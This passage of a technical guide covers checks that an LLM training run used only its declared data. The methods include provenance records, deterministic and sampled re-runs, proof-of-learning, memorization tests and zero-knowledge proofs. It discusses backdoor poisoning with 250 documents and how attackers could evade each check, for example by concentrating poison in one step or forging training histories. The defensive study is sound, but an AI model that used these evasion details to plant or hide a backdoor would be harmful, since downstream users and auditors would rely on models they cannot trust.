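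| Checkpoints | Each segment's starting digest with the previous ending digest | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| Logs | Roots in the record with the outside copies; gaps in numbering | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| Earlier artifacts | Records for the base model and datasets with the same policy | Not reported | Not reported |

No single check would have caught both attacks by detecting the actual problem. Requiring Level 3 would have rejected the GHAPPIER release because of its platform, but the attacker could have done the same thing on a platform that met Level 3. Only the code check addresses the attack itself. SLSA version 1.2 added a *Source* track for this purpose. It records how a commit was created, including whether the project required a review.

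The verifier needs the expected values from somewhere other than the record. If the record is the only evidence that "large-model-november" was supposed to use a certain commit, checking the commit against the record can't show that it was the approved one. The approved manifest, the list of trusted platforms and the outside copies of the log roots should all come from separate sources.

Some models, particularly those from public sites, will arrive with incomplete evidence. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes an automatic gate that can allow, block or quarantine a model. In its example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a file format that can run code when opened. The gate scans the file, quarantines it and lists what is missing. The team can then ask for a signed version in a safer format, or open the file in a sandbox and block it if it starts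 unexpected programs or contacts outside servers.

The proposal has no test results yet. Tan and colleagues plan to measure how many attack steps the gate catches, how long it takes and how often it stops harmless models. The number of exceptions matters too, because people will learn to override a gate that quarantines most models.

An outside customer usually can't run all of these checks, since few companies will share their storage logs or job history. For this situation, SLSA has a format called the verification summary attestation. A verifier with access to the evidence checks it and signs a short statement of the result, and customers check that statement instead. They have to trust the verifier, so it should not be the team that trained the model. The summary should also state the policy applied and the date, because a dataset that passed may later be found to be poisoned.

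## Check the training run by independent means

An attacker who controls the platform might make the manifest, the logs and the signed record agree with one another, but the weights can be checked separately. If the record lists everything that went into a model, someone else should be able to repeat the training and get the same weights. If the weights differ, something outside the record may have affected them.

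SLSA calls a build "reproducible" if repeating it with the same inputs gives identical output, and "verified reproducible" if two or more independent platforms corroborate its provenance. A well-designed verified reproducible setup can meet every Build level. However, if all the platforms run the same pipeline software, one flaw in it could let an attacker compromise them all. For training, the checker should therefore use separately administered machines and compare the data with the approved digests.

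A repeat can't expose poison in approved data or code, because the second run would learn it too.

### Why two runs produce different weights

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, give an example in single precision, a common number format:

(10⁸ + 10⁻⁶) − 10⁸ = 0

(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁶

Most of the variation between training runs comes from attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others. Hundreds of processors inside a GPU compute pieces of the same gradient, and each adds its piece to a shared total when it finishes. The finishing order varies from run to run, so the total varies slightly, and the difference carries into every later step.

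Engineers can make the processors add their partial results in a fixed order, but some then have to wait. Qiang and colleagues report that this reduces the speed of the gradient calculation for attention by up to 37.9%. Their improved scheduling makes the fixed-order version up to 1.28 times as fast. Most other operations in large-scale training can be made repeatable with little overhead.

The effect on a whole training step is much smaller. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100 GPUs with and without a fixed order. Fixing the order made steps take 1.6% longer with sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% with 4,096, and 8.2% with 8,192. That would add $160,000 to $820,000 to the cost of the hypothetical $10 million run.

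Larger runs could slow down more because they often split each layer across several GPUs, which then have to combine their results constantly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found two repeatable settings for this exchange, and the better one reduced its bandwidth by 64%. They expect most of the delay to overlap with computation, but have not measured the effect on a full run.

Fixing the order of operations on one machine doesn't guarantee the same result on another. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that a language model's outputs can change with the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size. The paper's method gives identical results for one kind of layer on three generations of GPU, but only when running a finished model. In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) fixed the order across different hardware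 for training as well, which added about 60% to the training time of a 1-billion-parameter model. Renting the same GPUs in the same arrangement will usually be cheaper for the checker.

Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because the model generates its own examples. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, have made generation repeatable with about 34% overhead. Working with another project, they achieved fully reproducible reinforcement learning.

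### Re-run a sample of the segments

Repeating a $10 million run costs another $10 million. A cheaper check repeats only some of the segments between checkpoints:

1. The platform fixes the digests of all the checkpoints, for example in the signed chain.
2. The checker chooses segments at random.
3. For each one, the checker loads the starting checkpoint, trains on the declared data in the declared order, and compares the result with the ending checkpoint.

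The choice of segments to check must stay secret until the digests are fixed, or an attacker could tamper only with segments that nobody will check. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the auditor commit to a secret random seed before training and reveal it only after the last digest is fixed. The trainer then can't predict which segments will be checked, and the commitment prevents the auditor from changing the selection.

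If a fraction f of the segments was altered and the checker re-runs k of them, the chance of catching at least one is about:

1 − (1 − f)^k

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered segment, the checker needs to check 29 randomly chosen segments if 10% were altered, 299 if 1% were altered, and 2,995 if 0.1% were altered. If a run has 10,000 segments and only one was altered, checking 299 would miss it about 97% of the time.

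In the example run, each hourly segment costs about $14,000 to repeat, so repeating 299 would cost $4.2 million. Because there are only 720 segments, a checker who never picks the same one twice needs about 250, but that is still more than a third of the run. Checking shorter segments would reduce the cost. If the run consists of 100,000 training steps of about 26 seconds each, repeating 299 steps would cost about $30,000.

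However, the checker needs the weights from just before each step it checks. Saving a 560 GB checkpoint at every step would take 56 petabytes. Starting from the hourly checkpoints would mean repeating half an hour of training, on average, to reach each chosen step. Checking single steps therefore works best during the run, while the earlier weights are still in memory.

The table shows the estimated chance of detecting 250 added documents, the number that was enough for a simple backdoor. This assumes that results are exactly repeatable, so that one extra document changes the digest.

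| Where the 250 documents are | Re-run 10 random hours afterward | Re-run 1% of steps during training |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered over the whole run | 97% | 92% |
| Scattered within one hour | 1.4% | 69% |
| All in one step | 1.4% | 1% |

An attacker who knows about the check has good reason to concentrate the poison. Each step reads about 260 MB, so the 250 documents would easily fit in a single step. But the 250-document study scattered its poisoned documents across steps, so its result doesn't show that a backdoor learned in one step would last.

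The checker should also re-run suspicious segments, such as those near a gap in the logs or an unexplained restart. A mismatch doesn't prove an attack, because a faulty chip can give wrong results without warning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list how to tell such errors from tampering as an open problem.

### Proof-of-learning and the attacks on it

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced segment checking for a different purpose, to settle who had trained a model. The trainer keeps a history of checkpoints and data, and a verifier repeats selected segments of the training. A thief who has only the final weights should need at least as much computation to fake that history as the owner used for training.

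The method allows for small differences between runs. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, give a later version of the comparison:

error = ‖Ŵ₁ − W₁‖ ÷ average of ‖Ŵ₁ − W₀‖ and ‖W₁ − W₀‖

W₀ is the starting checkpoint, W₁ is the recorded ending checkpoint, Ŵ₁ is the verifier's result, and ‖ ‖ measures the distance between two sets of weights. The segment passes if the error is below a chosen limit.

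Researchers soon found ways to cheat proof-of-learning. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) describes attacks by someone who has the finished weights and can modify the training data. Choi and colleagues explain that the attacker can add carefully chosen noise to the examples so that each update moves the weights toward the stolen model. The attacker can also start from supposedly random weights that are already close to that model. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) gives examples of false training histories that pass verification despite containing updates that honest training could not produce.

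According to Arun and colleagues, the verifier reruns the training segments where the weights changed most. That seems risky, because an attacker can keep the false updates small. Choosing segments at random avoids this weakness.

For a company checking its own run, a bigger problem is that proof-of-learning protects only against attackers who use less computation than the original training. It doesn't protect against an insider who adds documents to a real run, because that run still uses the full amount of computation. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) assumes a rational attacker and aims to check that people paid for computing work actually did it. That doesn't help against an insider who wants to plant a backdoor and has no interest in saving computation.

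The tolerance is also too loose to catch a small amount of poisoned data. If all 250 documents were in one hour of the example run, they would make up about 0.006% of that hour's data, and their effect on the weights could easily be smaller than the normal variation between runs. Exact repeatability is worth the effort because it removes the need for a tolerance.

### Look for traces of the declared data

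Choi and colleagues wanted to show which data had produced a model, even if the trainer was willing to put great resources into faking the training history. Their verifier receives the data, code and checkpoints, and must keep them confidential. The trainer must also commit to a random seed that determines the initial weights and the data order. This commitment blocks the known attacks on proof-of-learning.

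The main new test uses the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. For a text d and a checkpoint W, the verifier calculates:

memorization = average loss on unseen texts − loss on d

Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text, so an unusually low loss means the model knows the text unusually well. In experiments with GPT-2 and with models of up to 1 billion parameters, this memorization was highest, on average, at the checkpoint right after the model had trained on the text, and then faded. If the texts declared for a segment of the training run show no such peak, the trainer probably didn't use them in that segment.

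The test needs only a small sample of the texts, and the methods can add as little as 1.3% to the computation of the original run. They can also estimate what share of the declared data the trainer skipped.

The test will not reveal a few hundred added documents, because a model trained on all the declared texts and 250 undeclared ones still shows the expected peaks. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that an efficient verifier will almost certainly miss a difference of a few examples, and *Training Witnesses* confirmed in its own experiments that the method can't reliably detect additions. The test is better suited to catching a largely invented training history, such as a supplier's claim to have trained on a licensed dataset that it never used.

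### Replay random steps as the run proceeds

*Training Witnesses* combines random replay with a lightweight record of every update. The system records a hash of the batch and short fingerprints of the weights and training state before and after the update. A random draw determines whether to replay the update only after this record is made, so the trainer can't know in advance which updates will be safe to alter.

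The fingerprint of the weights is fast to compute because it covers only part of the information in them. The researchers tried to change a 100-million-parameter model's behavior without changing its fingerprint, and the system detected every altered version they reported. When it replayed 1% of updates, the system also almost always detected data that had been added, removed or substituted in the amounts earlier studies had found sufficient for poisoning. The researchers had spread these changes evenly over the run, which makes them easiest for random checks to catch.

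The largest model tested had 2 billion parameters and trained on two GPUs. Training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The slowdown was smallest when the GPUs already spent much of their time exchanging data, because the system could do its copying during those exchanges. Many large runs also spend much of their time exchanging data, but nobody has reported a test on hundreds of GPUs.

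The fast version relies on an obfuscated program that runs on the trainer's own machine and signs the record. The version's security depends on the trainer being unable to forge or extract this program. A platform administrator with months to study it might succeed, so a company should try to run the signing part on a machine that the training team doesn't control. The paper also describes a version that uses cryptographic proofs instead of the obfuscated program, but it would be slower.

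### Train twice and settle disagreements

Optimistic verification accepts a result unless someone challenges it. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the trainer computes at higher precision than usual and saves its rounding decisions. An auditor with a different type of GPU can then round the same way and repeat the training exactly. The method slows training, takes extra storage, and had not yet been adapted to runs on many machines. Everyone also has to trust the auditor, who needs to see the weights.

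*Verde* needs less trust in any one party. A client gives the same job to two or more trainers, and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, a referee finds the first point at which they differ:

1. Each trainer sends the digests of its checkpoints, and the referee finds the first one that doesn't match.
2. The trainers repeat that part of the run with more frequent checkpoints until they have narrowed the disagreement to one step.
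3. They send digests for each operation within the step, and the referee recomputes the first operation on which they differ.

The referee does very little work, because a single operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. With 20 checkpoints at each level, the trainers repeat less than 6% of the run to settle a dispute.

The client gets the right result if at least one trainer is honest, but may accept a wrong one if all of them cheat. This method would reveal even one added document, anywhere in the run, as long as another trainer used only the declared data. It costs at least twice as much as ordinary training. With the 60% overhead that Arun and colleagues measured for operations that match across different hardware, two copies of a $10 million run would cost $32 million. A $2,000 fine-tuning job would cost $6,400, which is often affordable.

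### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer convince others that a calculation is correct without showing them the data or the weights. The trainer first commits to both with short cryptographic fingerprints. Software then turns the training into a long list of equations and produces a proof that all of them hold. Anyone can check the proof quickly, without trusting the trainer's hardware.

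Producing the proof takes far longer than the training because the proof has to cover every intermediate value and uses exact integer arithmetic, for which AI chips are poorly suited (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*). Proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The work fits on one 80 GB GPU only because the software handles the layers one at a time.

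The systems have quickly scaled to larger models. *zkDL* (2023) took less than a second per update, but for a model with only 10 million parameters. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presented Kaizen, which takes about 15 minutes to prove each round of training for an image model called VGG-11. VeriLoRA (2026) handles language models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. Xia and colleagues report that it takes 122 to 249 seconds per step, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself.

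VeriLoRA is practical only because it covers a light form of fine-tuning called LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the main weights unchanged. Proving a 500-step job at 249 seconds per step would take about 35 hours on one GPU. At the same thousandfold ratio, proving the whole $10 million run would cost $10 billion.

Linked proofs of every training step would reveal even one added document, because the final weights would not follow from the committed dataset. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) states that a proof fails if the trainer swaps in a sample that the declared rules don't allow. However, these systems first convert the model to a simpler number format, so they don't prove the exact calculation that a GPU performs in ordinary training.

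Some proofs with similar names do not cover the training data. In Liang, Guo and colleagues' *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the trainer commits to a finished model, the auditor chooses some test texts, and the trainer proves how well the model predicts them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the main operations on a 512-token text took 131 seconds. A model with a backdoor could easily pass unless the auditor happened to include the trigger in the test texts.

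Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way to extend proofs to the largest training runs. The trainer would prove only randomly chosen parts of the calculation, in the number format that the GPUs used. An auditor's device on the network cables would record the traffic between machines, providing evidence that did not come from the trainer. The researchers estimate that this would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model and that a first deployable version is about three years away. Nobody has yet demonstrated the kind of proof the method needs for the gradient calculation, even on a model with a million parameters. Because the method relies on sampling, it would usually miss a single altered step.

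### When to add an independent check

| Method | Largest model tested | Reported cost | Would it reveal 250 added documents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization tests, Choi and colleagues | 1 billion parameters | From 1.3% more computation | No |
| Random replay, *Training Witnesses* | 2 billion | Up to 19% longer | Probably, if they are spread over many steps |
| Two full runs, *Verde* | 1 billion | At least double, plus about 60% per run across different hardware | Yes, if one trainer is honest |
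| Proof of every LoRA step, VeriLoRA | 13 billion | About 1,000 times the training time | Yes, if linked proofs cover the whole job |
| Proof of a test score, *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion | About 2 minutes for a short text | No, unless the test includes the trigger |

The company should check the harvested logs first, because this takes few resources and can reveal an undeclared file even if the run used it in only one step. Repeating the training is useful for finding reads that the logs miss, and when the company has reason to doubt the logs.

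Repeating the whole fine-tuning job often makes sense, and it is worth the money for any high-stakes model. Checking a $2,000 job on the same type of hardware, with an 8% slowdown for exact repeatability, would add about $2,300 to the cost. The repeat would reveal a thousand false transcripts no matter how the attacker arranged them.

On the $10 million run, re-running ten random hours would cost about $140,000, plus up to $820,000 to make the training repeatable. This expense is reasonable for a base model that many others will build on, or for a run on machines whose administrators the company doesn't fully trust. If the main worry is a short burst of poison, the company should replay random steps during training instead. A 19% slowdown would cost $1.9 million. If a hidden failure would cost $200 million, the check would have to make that failure about one percentage point less likely to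 pay for itself.

An outside customer can ask for a re-run by an auditor whom both sides trust. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a proposal for checking AI developers who do not trust one another, also favors re-running random samples on computers with no outside connection. It keeps zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative if they mature. For now, such proofs are mainly worth considering for a small LoRA job where the trainer can't show anyone the data.
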